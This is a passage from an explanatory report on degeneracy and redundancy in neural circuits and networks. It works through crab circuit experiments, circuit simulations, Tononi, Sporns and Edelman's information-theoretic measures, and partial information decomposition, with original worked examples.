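The hormone affected the two rhythms differently, although it activated the same ionic current in the same neuron in both circuits. Paclet and Duprat explain that Powell and colleagues checked this with a dynamic clamp, which uses a computer to imitate an ionic current in a living cell. The different responses must therefore come from the circuits around that neuron rather than from the place where the hormone acts. The stretch neuron, by contrast, acted through different synapses in the two circuits but had the same effect in both.

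For Paclet and Duprat, the same two circuits with the same output are degenerate with respect to the hormone and redundant with respect to the sensory signal. Powell and colleagues call the circuits degenerate in both cases and conclude that degenerate circuits may respond to a perturbation similarly or differently. Their description fits the sensory result better, because the stretch neuron produced the same outcome in two different ways. "Redundant" would suggest that the two circuits handle the signal in the same way, which the experiment ruled out.

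Paclet and Duprat come close to this position when they say what would refute their proposal. They would accept that a set of solutions is redundant in the strict sense if no perturbation, applied anywhere and for any length of time, could separate them. By that standard, two circuits are degenerate if even one perturbation separates them. The sensory signal doesn't change this, because it is only a perturbation that fails to reveal the difference. The classification still depends on perturbations, but one experiment can establish degeneracy, while redundancy remains unprovable, as it is under Whitacre and Bender's definition.

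The length of a perturbation matters too. During a movement of a few hundred milliseconds, two motor units (a motor neuron and the muscle fibres it controls) may be interchangeable if they can produce the same force. Over weeks of training or immobility, the composition of their fibres can change, and they may stop being equivalent. Paclet and Duprat also mention experiments in which the crab's ganglion spent a long time in high potassium or at unusual temperatures. It recovered a rhythm close to its original one, so recordings under normal conditions would not have revealed the change, but it responded differently to the next disturbance.

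### Does the verdict depend on the experimenter?

Paclet and Duprat argue that degeneracy does not depend on the experimenter's opinion, even if the experimenter chooses the output and the perturbation needed to judge it. They compare it to solubility. Table salt dissolves in water but not in cooking oil, so its solubility depends on the solvent. A chemist chooses the solvent but does not decide whether the salt dissolves in it. Similarly, Powell and colleagues chose the hormone, but they did not decide that it would affect the two circuits differently.

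The comparison with solubility answers the charge that degeneracy is subjective, but it is less helpful against the charge that the choice is arbitrary. Chemists who call a substance soluble without naming a solvent usually mean in water, so they understand one another. Researchers who study neural circuits have no default disturbance. They could agree to use only disturbances the system meets in normal life, but a crab encounters both hormones and stretched muscles, so this rule would still allow both of Paclet and Duprat's verdicts. Researchers can also define "the same rhythm" more or less strictly, whereas solubility has a standard scale, in grams per litre.

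An investigator who is free to choose what counts as the same output could reach almost any verdict. If the output includes every detail of a circuit's activity, no two circuits have the same output, and neither degeneracy nor redundancy applies. If it includes very little, such as whether the animal is alive, many different parts appear to do the same job. A claim that two parts are degenerate is therefore informative only if it comes with the output, the tolerance and the perturbations. Two researchers who report opposite verdicts may both be correct because they tested different things.

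### Degeneracy within one system and across many

Researchers also use "degeneracy" to describe different whole systems that produce the same output, such as the different circuits that produce one stomach rhythm in different crustaceans. *Neural and genetic degeneracy underlies Caenorhabditis elegans feeding behavior* describes degeneracy among parts of one system. In this small worm, four types of neuron form several direct and indirect pathways that excite the pharynx, its feeding organ. Each worm has all these pathways, so one could continue to work if another failed.

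The simulated stomach rhythms in *Brain's Best Kept Secret* belong to separate circuits and come from *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004). Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated the pyloric rhythm, a cycle of three bursts that the stomatogastric ganglion also generates. Their model had three neurons and seven synapses. They used five versions of two of the neurons and six of the third, and gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to dominate the receiving neuron. All the combinations made 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits.

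Prinz and colleagues compared the output of these circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters. The number of circuits that produced the same rhythm depended on how strictly they defined "the same".

| Requirement | Circuits that met it |
|---|---|
| The neurons burst in the right order, with a pause after the first | 4,047,375 (20%) |
| In addition, 15 features of the rhythm lie within the range found in lobsters | 452,516 (2.2%) |
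| In addition, all 15 features lie within 10% of those of one chosen circuit | 207, 633 or 534 for a slow, medium or fast circuit |

Even in the small groups that met the strictest requirement, most synapses varied over the whole range of strengths. Among the 452,516 circuits, the one clear exception was the synapse from the LP neuron to the PY neuron. Its strength exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of them, although the simulation allowed up to 100. This synapse is also weak in real animals.

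*When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a similar effect of how the output is defined, in another simulation of the pyloric rhythm. The three neurons could start and stop firing in ten different orders and still meet the basic criteria. The circuits that also matched the timing in real animals all had the same order. But their parameters still varied widely, and seven of the 15 covered more than 94% of the permitted range.

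A circuit has many more adjustable parameters than its rhythm has measurable features, so we should expect many settings to produce the same rhythm. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* makes this point and calls the hidden variation "cryptic", since only a perturbation reveals it. Prinz and colleagues tested each circuit under one condition and noted that fewer might qualify if they also had to work under the chemicals that normally modulate the ganglion. Later work, summarised by Powell and colleagues, found that circuits with different parameters can respond reliably to normal disturbances, while extreme disturbances disrupt them in different ways. Researchers dispute how far the simulations apply to living animals. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of models is an adequate way to find out how real circuits are built.

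Even if the simulations are accurate, they do not show that any one circuit has a backup. Suppose a system has two parts that contribute a and b to an output, a + b, which has to equal 10. The settings (10, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 10) all work, and each part can take any value from 0 to 10 if the other supplies the rest. But if the system at (5, 5) loses its first part, the output falls to 5. The system at (0, 10) can lose its first part without harm only because that part was contributing nothing. If the output were instead the larger of a and b, a system at (10, 10) would still have an output of 10 after losing either part, so each part would be a backup for the other.

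The pyloric simulations resemble the sum in one respect. Every synapse had a strength of zero in some of the working circuits, so no particular synapse is necessary for the rhythm. But a circuit that has a given synapse may still fail without it, because the other synapses may have the wrong strengths. An animal might adjust those strengths after the loss, and Prinz and colleagues suggest that such adjustments could explain why some mutations have little effect. The other solutions would then be useful because the circuit could change to one of them, which a trained transformer cannot do while its weights stay fixed.

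### Many trained networks and many parameter settings

The same gap exists between a population of artificial networks and any one of its members. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied networks that feed their own activity back to themselves at each step. According to Paclet and Duprat, Huang and colleagues trained many such networks independently and compared them in pairs, measuring how much the networks differed in their weights, activity, and errors on inputs unlike those used in training. On more demanding tasks, the weights differed more but the behaviour differed less.

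The comparison of errors on new inputs is close to what Paclet and Duprat require, since it tests solutions outside the conditions in which they were equivalent. But all three quantities measure differences between networks, so none can be calculated for a single network. A hundred networks might solve a task in a hundred different ways while each depends completely on one irreplaceable component. Or all hundred might have the same weights and so show no degeneracy by these measures, even though each contains several backups.

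"Degeneracy" can also describe the parameters of a model. *Degeneracy in Negative Feedback (NFBL) and Incoherent Feedforward (IFFL) Loops* uses the word for biological models in which several combinations of parameter values give identical observable patterns. In machine learning, this sense is central to singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed to describe models in which many parameter settings compute the same function.

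For example, a model with parameters a and b that outputs f(x) = abx computes 6x perfectly at (1, 6), (2, 3), (12, 0.5) and every other point on the curve ab = 6. If the error is (ab − 6)², then near any such point, the settings with an error below a small value ε form a band around the curve, with a width proportional to √ε. If the error is a² + b², only a = b = 0 is perfect, and the settings with an error below ε fill a disc of area πε. When ε is small, √ε is much larger than ε, so the first model has many more settings that are almost perfect. In such cases, Watanabe's learning coefficient is the exponent of ε, which is ½ for the band and 1 for the disc. A lower coefficient means a more degenerate model in this sense.

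None of these settings gives the model a backup, because setting either parameter to zero at any point on the curve, including (2, 3), reduces the output to zero. The two parameters are successive steps in one calculation, and someone would have to adjust one to make up for a change in the other.

Paclet and Duprat distinguish their use of the word from this one on the grounds that parameter settings which compute the same function can never diverge. Such settings do respond identically to every input, but they can respond differently to a change inside the model. If a researcher adds 1 to the intermediate value ax before the model multiplies it by b, the output rises by 3 at the setting (2, 3) and by 6 at (1, 6). The choice of perturbation therefore matters here too, particularly for measures that rely on injected noise, like those of Tononi and colleagues.

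Backups can contribute to degeneracy in parameter space. If the output is the larger of two parts' values, a and b, and should equal 10, then a = 10 gives zero error with any b up to 10. If the first part fails, the second can restore all of the output at b = 10, half of it at b = 5, and none of it at b = 0. These settings all give the same output while both parts are intact, so a researcher cannot tell from the number of equivalent settings which one a given network has, and has to disturb the network's parts to find out.

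## The measures of Tononi, Sporns and Edelman

Tononi and colleagues based their two measures on how a system's output changes when an experimenter disturbs some of its elements, so the measures follow the functional reading of both terms. The experimenter disturbs each group of elements and finds how much information the group then carries about the output. Redundancy (R) and degeneracy (D_N) summarise how this information grows as the group gets larger.

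### Injecting noise into part of a system

The system X has n elements, which influence a set of outputs O through fixed connections. At the start nothing varies, so the mutual information between X and O is zero. The experimenter then follows these steps:

1. Choose a subset S containing k of the n elements.
2. Add random noise to each element in S. The noise has the same variance for every element, and the noise in one element is independent of the noise in the others.
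3. Let the disturbance spread through the system and record the output.
4. Compute the mutual information between S and O. This quantity is MI^P(S;O), where P stands for perturbation.
5. Remove the noise and repeat the procedure for every other subset, up to the whole system.

Because everything outside S is still, any variation in the output that depends on the system must have started in S. Each element in S must receive independent noise, because if two elements received the same noise, each would appear to have the other's influence as well as its own. A system of four elements has 15 subsets to test and a system of eight has 255. Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011), in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, point out that there are roughly 10³⁰ ways to divide a network of 100 elements in two.

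A stairwell lamp has four switches, one on each floor, and flipping any of them turns the lamp on or off. If an experimenter sets one switch at random and leaves the other three alone, that switch's position determines whether the lamp is lit, so MI^P is 1 bit. If the experimenter sets all four at random, their positions together still determine whether the lamp is lit. MI^P for the whole system is also 1 bit, because a lamp with two states can't carry more.

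If people on every floor flipped switches at random, an observer could infer nothing about the lamp from the position of one switch, because the other three could have reversed its effect. Each switch would therefore have zero observed mutual information with the lamp, although any of them can control it. The perturbation procedure detects this control because it keeps the other switches still.

Holding the other elements still also requires choosing a state for them, and this choice can change MI^P. Suppose a lamp has two switches in series and lights only when both are closed. If one switch rests open, moving the other has no effect and MI^P is zero, but if it rests closed, the other switch fully controls the lamp and MI^P is 1 bit. The resting state makes no difference in a linear system, where an element's effect is the same whatever the others are doing. Tononi and colleagues used Gaussian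 (bell-curve) activity, whose entropy can be computed from variances and covariances alone.

MI^P measures how much an element can influence the output, not how much the system would lose without it. Degeneracy in the 1999 sense is high when many small subsets can each affect the output substantially. Kocaoglu and Alexander instead describe a system as highly degenerate if changing the state of a subset does not affect the output. That might describe the result of an ablation, but a subset that cannot affect the output has an MI^P of zero and adds nothing to D_N.

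### Redundancy as a surplus

The redundancy measure compares the elements taken one at a time with the whole system:

R(X;O) = Σ MI^P(Xᵢ;O) − MI^P(X;O)

where the sum runs over the n single elements Xᵢ. If each element controls something different, the individual amounts add up to the total and R is zero. Four switches that each control a separate lamp carry 1 bit each and 4 bits together, so R = 4 − 4 = 0. The four stairwell switches also carry 1 bit each, but they carry only 1 bit together, so R = 4 − 1 = 3 bits. The surplus arises because the sum counts the same bit four times.

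R can be negative when elements achieve together what none can achieve alone, which is called synergy. Setting both series switches at random lights the lamp a quarter of the time, so the pair carries about 0.81 bits. If the switches rest open, neither carries any information alone, and R = 0 − 0.81 = −0.81. If they rest closed, with the same wiring, each carries 1 bit alone, and R = 2 − 0.81 = 1.19.

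Paclet and Duprat therefore describe R as redundancy minus synergy, and warn that R can be zero even when there is redundancy. For example, a building might have one lamp controlled by two stairwell switches and another controlled by two switches in series that rest open. The first pair contributes 1 bit to R and the second contributes −0.81 bits, so R is only 0.19 bits, even though the stairwell switches are fully interchangeable.

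Albert and colleagues also point out that R is a single number for the system, so it does not identify the redundant elements. To find out which elements could replace one another, an investigator would have to examine the values for individual subsets.

### Degeneracy as an area

R uses only the smallest subsets and the largest one. The degeneracy measure uses every size in between:

D_N(X;O) = Σₖ [ ⟨MI^P(Xₖ;O)⟩ − (k/n) MI^P(X;O) ]

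Here k runs from 1 to n, Xₖ is a subset of k elements, and the angle brackets mean an average over all subsets of that size. The second term is the share of the total that k elements would carry if information were proportional to their number. In a system of four elements, one would carry a quarter of the total and two would carry half.

The formula is easier to follow as a graph, with subset size on the horizontal axis and information about the output on the vertical axis. A straight line rises from zero to the total for the whole system. A curve shows the average information that subsets of each size carry. D_N is the sum of the gaps between the curve and the line, or roughly the area between them. The curve and the line always meet at k = n, where both reach the total.

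For the stairwell lamp, the curve is at 1 bit for a single switch and stays there. The line passes through 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The gaps are 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so D_N is 1.5 bits. When each switch has its own lamp, the curve and the line coincide and D_N is zero. For the series switches that rest open, the curve lies below the line and D_N is negative.

Tononi and colleagues also expressed D_N in terms of bipartitions, which are ways of dividing the system into two parts. If S is one part and X∖S is the rest, then

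overlap = MI^P(S;O) + MI^P(X∖S;O) − MI^P(X;O)

This is the information about the output that both parts can supply, minus any that they supply only together. D_N is half the sum, over all sizes k, of the average overlap. The sum is halved because it counts each division twice, once with S as the chosen part and once with S as the rest. For the stairwell lamp, every division gives an overlap of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Sizes 1, 2 and 3 contribute 1 bit each, so D_N is half of 3, which is again 1.5 bits.

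Albert and colleagues write this version as a sum over all subsets, without the average. The two forms agree only if the overlaps are averaged within each subset size. Otherwise the middle sizes count more heavily, since a system of four elements has six pairs but only four single elements.

A further form, which Paclet and Duprat use, expresses degeneracy through redundancy:

D_N(X;O) = Σₖ [ (k/n) R(X;O) − ⟨R(Xₖ;O)⟩ ]

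R(Xₖ;O) is the redundancy within a subset of k elements, calculated as if that subset were the whole system. D_N is large if the system as a whole has a lot of overlap but small groups of its elements have little. Paclet and Duprat explain that the elements of such a system appear to do the same thing when viewed together, but each has some effects of its own.

### Four elements, wired in three ways

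The following example was made up for this report, and all its figures can be recomputed from the formula below. Four elements send signals to one or more output channels. Each channel adds up the signals it receives, weighted by connection strength, plus its own noise. The noise injected into each disturbed element has a variance of 1, and the noise in each output channel has a variance of 0.01. The channel noise is included because a continuous signal could carry unlimited information without it.

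The three versions of the system differ only in their connections:

- Separate channels: each element drives its own channel with strength 1.
- One shared channel: all four elements drive the same channel with strength 1, so they are copies of one another.
- Two channels at different angles: each element drives two channels with strengths cos θ and sin θ, where θ is 0, 45, 90 or 135 degrees.

In the third version, the element at 0 degrees affects only the first channel and the one at 90 degrees affects only the second. The element at 45 degrees raises both channels, while the one at 135 degrees raises the second and lowers the first. Any two elements together can move the output in every direction, but no two have the same effect. The elements therefore overlap in what they can do without being interchangeable, which is what degeneracy means on the functional reading.

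For Gaussian signals in one channel, k disturbed elements carry

MI^P = ½ log₂(1 + 100k)

bits, where 100 is the injected variance divided by the channel noise. One element carries ½ log₂ 101 = 3.33 bits, and four copies carry ½ log₂ 401 = 4.32 bits. With two channels, the formula becomes

MI^P = ½ log₂[(1 + a)(1 + b) − c²]

where a, b and c are 100 times the sums of cos² θ, sin² θ and sin θ cos θ over the disturbed elements. For the elements at 0 and 45 degrees, a = 150, b = 50 and c = 50, so MI^P = ½ log₂ 5201 = 6.17 bits. The elements at 0 and 90 degrees do not interfere with each other at all, and they carry 6.66 bits.

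| Average information in bits | Separate channels | One shared channel | Two channels at angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One element | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Two elements | 6.66 | 3.83 | 6.33 |
| Three elements | 9.99 | 4.12 | 7.15 |
| Four elements | 13.32 | 4.32 | 7.65 |
| R | 0 | 8.99 | 5.67 |
| D_N | 0 | 4.79 | 5.34 |

With separate channels, each element adds the same amount, so both measures are zero. The copies give R = 4 × 3.33 − 4.32 = 8.99. Their proportional line passes through 1.08, 2.16 and 3.24. The gaps are therefore 2.25, 1.66 and 0.87, which sum to 4.79 before rounding. For the elements at different angles, the gaps are 1.42, 2.51 and 1.42, which sum to 5.34.

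The two systems with overlap have very different gaps even though their D_N values are close. The gap for the copies is greatest for a single element, because one copy already carries most of what the four can carry. For the angled elements, it is greatest for pairs, because two of them can cover both channels and a third adds little. The systems differ even more clearly in the redundancy within pairs, with an R of 2.83 bits for two copies and an average of 0.32 bits for two angled elements.

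The table also shows how much information the system loses when it loses one element completely. The loss is 3.33 bits with separate channels, 0.50 bits with angled elements and 0.21 bits with copies. Three angled elements still carry 7.15 bits, far more than three copies, because they can control two channels. In this example, the angled elements protect a larger range of outputs than the copies do, and nearly as well.

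These results depend on how much noise the experimenter injects.

| Injected variance | D_N, one shared channel | D_N, two channels at angles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.79 | 5.34 |
| 0.1 | 2.38 | 2.27 |
| 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.010 |

When the injected noise is weak compared with the noise in the channels, every added element helps make the signal detectable, even if it is a copy. Information then grows almost in proportion to the number of elements, and both measures approach zero. With the same connections, the angled elements have the higher D_N at a variance of 1, but the copies have the higher D_N at 0.1 and below. Albert and colleagues describe the noise in the 1999 procedure as a small fixed amount, so anyone comparing values of D_N also needs to know how small it was relative to the noise in the output.

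### Why copies do not score zero

The stairwell switches are perfect copies in the sense that each alone carries all the information that the system carries. Suppose this is true of n elements, and call the total M. The sum for single elements is then nM, so

R = nM − M = (n − 1)M

The curve is at M for every subset size, so the gap at size k is M − (k/n)M. Adding these gaps from k = 1 to n gives

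D_N = nM − (n + 1)M/2 = (n − 1)M/2

For four switches and 1 bit, the formulas again give R = 3 and D_N = 1.5. The copies in the worked example fall slightly short of this limit because four independent sources of noise in one channel carry about 1 bit more than a single source.

This result conflicts with Paclet and Duprat's claim that a fully redundant system is not degenerate, because the two terms in their version of D_N cancel completely. They reason that if the elements are copies, the overlap within a small group is proportional to the group's size. But a single element has nothing to overlap with, so its redundancy is zero, whereas a proportional share of the system's redundancy R would be R/n. For perfect copies, the overlap within k elements is (k − 1)M and the proportional share is (k/n)(n − 1)M. The share is larger by M(1 − k/n), which is positive for every subset smaller than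 the whole.

Among systems in which no subset carries more information than the whole, perfect copies have the highest possible D_N for a given total M. The curve cannot rise above M in these systems, and for perfect copies it is at M from the first element onwards. A high D_N relative to M therefore does not show that elements differ in their effects.

Copies do have a low D_N relative to their redundancy. In the worked example, and in any linear system with independent Gaussian noise, an added element contributes less on average when more elements are already in the subset. Because of these diminishing returns, the curve cannot fall below a straight line joining its values at k = 1 and k = n. The gap is R/n at k = 1 and zero at k = n, so D_N, the sum of the gaps, is at least R/2. For perfect copies, it is exactly R/2. The near-copies in the example have a D_N/R of 0.53, compared with 0.94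 for the angled elements.

A larger idealised case shows how the two measures vary together. Suppose each of eight elements carries m bits alone, and each element added to a subset contributes another m bits until the subset has r elements. Further elements add nothing, so any r of the eight are enough to control the output fully. The total information is rm bits, R is (8 − r)m, and D_N is r(8 − r)m/2.

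| Elements needed for full control | Total | R | D_N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect copies) | m | 7m | 3.5m |
| 2 | 2m | 6m | 6m |
| 4 | 4m | 4m | 8m |
| 7 | 7m | m | 3.5m |
| 8 (independent elements) | 8m | 0 | 0 |

D_N is highest when half the elements are enough to control the output, and lower when fewer or more are needed. Eight perfect copies therefore have the same D_N as eight elements of which seven are needed, although the first system can lose any seven elements and still control the output, while the second can lose only one. R is 7m for the first system and m for the second. In this family of systems, D_N/R is r/2, so the two measures together give the number of elements needed, which neither gives alone.

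### Independent, fully connected and selected networks

Tononi and colleagues tested the measures on simulated neural networks with different connections and illustrated the method with a system of eight elements. Degeneracy was low in networks whose elements each affected the output independently, and in redundant networks, where many elements could affect the output in a similar way but had no independent effects. It was high in networks where many elements could affect the output in a similar way and also had independent effects. Tononi and colleagues obtained highly degenerate networks by selecting for degeneracy.

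Later papers give more detail on the two kinds of network with low degeneracy. Kocaoglu and Alexander report that information rose in a straight line with subset size when the elements were unconnected, so degeneracy was zero. Paclet and Duprat report that a fully interconnected network had high overlap between contributions and low degeneracy, because all its units influenced the output in the same way. In the degenerate networks, information at first rose faster than the straight line, and the gap then narrowed to zero as the subset approached the whole system.

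The result for unconnected networks follows from the formula. The result for the fully connected network is harder to reconcile with the formula, because if a system of near-copies shows diminishing returns and has a high R, its D_N cannot be near zero. A fully connected network with an R of 7 bits would have a D_N of at least 3.5 bits. Very weak noise could bring the D_N of copies close to zero, but R would then also be close to zero, which would not fit the description of high overlap.

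The simulations and the formula agree if "low" means lower than in the degenerate networks. In the idealised systems of eight elements, perfect copies have a D_N of 3.5m, less than half the 8m of the system where any four elements are enough. The copies also have a higher R, at 7m compared with 4m. This matches the pattern Tononi and colleagues describe, in which redundant systems have high R and degenerate systems have high D_N.

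The copies score lower on D_N in this comparison because their total information is low. Eight copies together carry only m bits, while the degenerate system carries 4m. Per bit of total information, the copies score higher, at 3.5 compared with 2 for the degenerate system. If the units of the fully connected network were nearly copies, its low degeneracy must also have come from a low total. This is an inference from the formula, not from the MI values in the simulated network.

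The finding that redundant systems have low degeneracy therefore depends on what the comparison holds constant. Comparing systems whose single elements are equally influential is reasonable, since copies then waste capacity that degenerate elements would use to control more of the output. But if two systems have the same total, perfect copies have the higher D_N. The same problem arises when the output is small. If the output is a single lamp, the total cannot exceed 1 bit however the switches are arranged, and four interchangeable switches reach the highest D_N available whenever no subset carries more information than the whole.

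### The link to neural complexity

D_N has the same form as neural complexity (C_N), a measure that Tononi, Sporns and Edelman had already developed to describe activity within the brain. Their 1996 paper, *A complexity measure for selective matching of signals by the brain*, describes C_N as a measure of the amount and variety of statistical correlation within a neural system. C_N is based on the mutual information between subsets of the system's own units, and requires no separate output.

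*Total correlation* is the quantity that takes the place of R. It is the sum of the entropies of the individual elements minus the entropy of the whole system:

TC(X) = Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X)

Total correlation is zero if the elements are independent and rises as they become more predictable from one another. *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* gives neural complexity as

C_N(X) = Σₖ [ (k/n) TC(X) − ⟨TC(Xₖ)⟩ ]

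which is the last of the three formulas for D_N with total correlation in place of redundancy. Complexity is high if small groups of elements are nearly independent while the system as a whole is far from independent. In a brain, the first condition corresponds to specialised regions (segregation) and the second to coordination among them (integration).

Complexity is low when the elements are all independent or all synchronised, and it peaks in between. Like D_N, it stays above zero when the elements are all synchronised. Four fair coins that always land the same way have a total correlation of 4 − 1 = 3 bits and a complexity of 1.5 bits, the same values as R and D_N for the stairwell lamp.

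In the 1999 simulations, networks selected for degeneracy also had high complexity, and Whitacre reports that complexity increased greatly whenever Tononi and colleagues increased degeneracy. Complexity was low when neurons fired independently and when firing was strongly correlated throughout the network. Tononi and colleagues took this as evidence that degeneracy and complexity are generally connected. They reasoned that a complex system is both integrated and segregated, while degenerate elements have effects that are both overlapping and independent.

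The similarity between the formulas makes such a connection plausible but does not guarantee one, because R depends on how the elements affect an output, while total correlation depends on how they vary with one another. The four elements at different angles have a D_N of 5.34 bits although no element influences any other. Their activity is independent even when all four receive noise, so their complexity is zero unless the output channels are counted as part of the system. In the simulated networks, the connections between neurons probably affected both measures, since a connection that lets one neuron influence the output through another also correlates their activity. Without such connections, or with a different choice of output, one measure can be high while the other is zero. For example, a network with a rich pattern of internal activity but no influence on the chosen output would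 have a high C_N and a D_N of zero.

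## Where the measures fail, and the alternatives

Tononi and colleagues tested D_N on small networks with weighted connections. Kocaoglu and Alexander tried it on random Boolean networks, which biologists use as simple models of genes that switch one another on and off. Each network had 10 nodes, each either on or off. A randomly chosen rule set a node's next state from the states of one or two others. For example, a gene might switch on if either of two other genes was on. Five randomly chosen nodes served as the output. To perturb a node, Kocaoglu and Alexander flipped its state with a probability of 0.25 at each of about 1,000 steps.

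They damaged the networks in two ways, cutting either only the incoming connections of randomly chosen nodes or both the incoming and outgoing ones. Each time, they cut all such connections one node at a time until the network had none left. If D_N measures how far different parts can do the same job, it should fall as the network loses connections, but it rose with both kinds of damage.

Kocaoglu and Alexander attribute the result to the nodes that became isolated. The rules contained no randomness, so an isolated node stayed in one state unless perturbed. They argue that the measure cannot distinguish such a node from one whose output is steady because the network protects it. To test this, they gave every node a 0.05 probability of flipping at random. Degeneracy then fell as the damage increased and was lowest when all the connections were gone. The two kinds of damage did not differ significantly.

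Their explanation is probably incomplete, because the formula gives a D_N of zero for a fully cut network even without the random flips. Only the perturbed nodes vary in such a network, and a perturbed node carries information about the output only if it is one of the five output nodes. On average, half the nodes in a subset are output nodes, so information grows in proportion to subset size, which makes D_N zero. The high values in the simulations must have come from some detail of how they were run or how the information was estimated.

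The random flips also partly defeat the purpose of the perturbation, because shared information indicates influence only if everything outside the perturbed subset stays fixed. Suppose nodes A and B both copy a node C, which is on half the time, and B is an output. If A is flipped a quarter of the time, it still equals B three-quarters of the time, so A and B share about 0.19 bits even though A has no effect on B.

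Kocaoglu and Alexander perturbed one random subset of each random network, rather than every subset, and averaged the results over many networks. Their averages therefore describe a class of networks, not any single one. They call the value for one subset size partial degeneracy. On average, partial degeneracy peaked when about half the nodes were perturbed and the damage was slight (around 10% of nodes in the Boolean networks). It was sometimes negative in individual simulations, and earlier studies of more realistic neurons and genetic networks had also found negative values. Kocaoglu and Alexander say the biological meaning of these values is unclear.

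They repeated the experiment with continuous versions of the networks, in which gene activity follows differential equations with noise, and found similar patterns. The peak moved to about 20% damage. To compute entropies, they counted a gene as on whenever its activity was above its own median. Every gene is then on half the time and has an entropy of 1 bit, whether its activity swings widely or barely changes, so this version does not measure the size of an effect.

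The method failed on larger networks. With 100 nodes, the estimated entropy stopped rising once more than about 20 were perturbed. An entropy estimated by counting states over 990 recorded steps cannot exceed log₂ 990, or 9.95 bits, while 100 independent nodes can carry 100 bits. Such a limit can make a system appear degenerate when it is not. If 100 independent elements each control their own output, D_N is zero. But if the estimates stop at 10 bits, any ten elements appear to be enough for full control, and D_N comes out at 10 × 90/2 = 450 bits.

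More recording would not solve the problem, because 100 nodes have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible states. Kocaoglu and Alexander conclude that it is "unfeasible to calculate degeneracy for even moderately sized networks" by the existing method.

### Redundancy and synergy in one number

A second difficulty concerns what R means even when the information can be computed exactly. Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, explains it with a system of two sources. The information that sources A and B carry about an output O has four possible parts: what only A provides, what only B provides, what both provide (shared information), and what appears only when the two are known together (synergy). Then

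I(A;O) = unique to A + shared

I(B;O) = unique to B + shared

I(A,B;O) = unique to A + unique to B + shared + synergy

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third gives shared information minus synergy. R has the same form, so it can be zero when shared information and synergy are present in equal amounts.

Barrett gives an example in which a variable X depends equally on its own previous value and on that of another variable, Y. With a connection strength of 0.5, the past of X carries 0.21 bits about the present of X, the past of Y carries 0.16 bits, and the two together carry 0.37 bits. The difference between the joint information and the sum of the separate amounts is therefore zero, even though, by the definition Barrett uses, the two pasts share 0.16 bits and have another 0.16 bits of synergy.

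The three equations contain four unknowns, so ordinary information theory cannot separate shared information from synergy. Partial information decomposition is a family of methods that define one of the four parts and derive the other three from the equations. Competing definitions can give different results even for very simple systems.

If two switches each control a separate lamp and both are set at random, each switch carries 1 bit about the pair of lamps, and together they carry 2 bits. Williams and Beer, who proposed the first of the definitions Barrett reviews, measure how much information each source gives about each outcome, take the smaller amount, and average over outcomes. Each switch doubles the probability of the actual outcome from a quarter to a half, which is 1 bit of information. The shared information is therefore 1 bit and the synergy must also be 1 bit, which is strange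 because the switches are independent.

Griffith and colleagues and, independently, Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a definition that avoids it. They keep each source's own relation to the output fixed, vary how the sources relate to one another, and find the smallest possible total information. Synergy is the information the real system carries beyond that minimum. In the lamp example, the lamps reveal the positions of both switches, so nothing can vary. The minimum is therefore the full 2 bits, and synergy and shared information are both zero.

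Barrett proved that these definitions, and another by Harder, Salge and Polani, agree if all the variables are Gaussian and the output is a single variable. The shared information is then the smaller of I(A;O) and I(B;O). This is easy to compute, but it means that the weaker source never has any unique information, and that the shared information does not depend on whether the sources are correlated. Barrett notes that the result does not extend to outputs with several variables.

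Outside that case, the definitions disagree widely. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) applies several of them to one distribution in which, by its reasoning, two sources each have some unique information and also share some. Four definitions give no unique information. Two others give no shared information, and one gives a negative amount of shared information.

Some of the properties that researchers want from a definition are incompatible. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that with three or more sources, no definition can meet all of these conditions:

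- No part of the decomposition is negative.
- Independent sources share no information about an output that simply records them all.
- Relabelling the values of a variable changes nothing.

*The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) points out that with more sources, the synergies can total more than the entropy of the whole system. For example, if you toss two coins and set a third so that the number of heads is always even, any two coins determine the third, though neither alone gives any information about it. There is therefore 1 bit of synergy about each coin, or 3 bits in all, but the three coins together have only 2 bits of entropy.

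Applying this to R is also complicated, because Barrett's subtraction takes all three amounts from a single situation in which both sources vary, while the 1999 procedure takes them from separate experiments, perturbing each element alone and then both together. The two results can have opposite signs.

For a stairwell lamp with two switches, Barrett's subtraction gives 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, pure synergy, while R is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Barrett found that in linear systems too, two independent Gaussian sources feeding one output have more synergy than shared information. With the noise levels used earlier for two copies in one channel, the excess is 2.83 bits, exactly the R of those two copies with the sign reversed. When both sources vary, each obscures the other's effect.

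R is therefore redundancy minus synergy only in a looser sense. It is the overlap between what elements can do alone, minus what they can do only together. A partial information decomposition would not simply split R into these two components, because it describes elements that vary at the same time.

A more basic obstacle is that some definitions of shared information would find none between independently perturbed elements, however they are wired. The 1999 procedure injects independent noise, so when it perturbs several elements at once, any information they share about the output must come from how the system combines their effects, which the literature calls mechanistic redundancy. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) gives a short proof that some definitions exclude this kind of redundancy altogether. Suppose that shared information is never negative,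 that two independent sources share nothing about a record of both, and that sources cannot share more about something computed from that record than about the record itself. The two sources then share exactly zero information about any output computed from them, because the amount can be neither above zero nor below it.

### A perfect backup can score below zero

The following example is original to this report. A system has two parts, each either working (1) or not working (0), and both rest at 1. A perturbation sets a part to 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one version, the output is 1 if at least one part works, so each part is a perfect backup for the other. In the other version, the output is 1 only if both parts work, so there is no backup.

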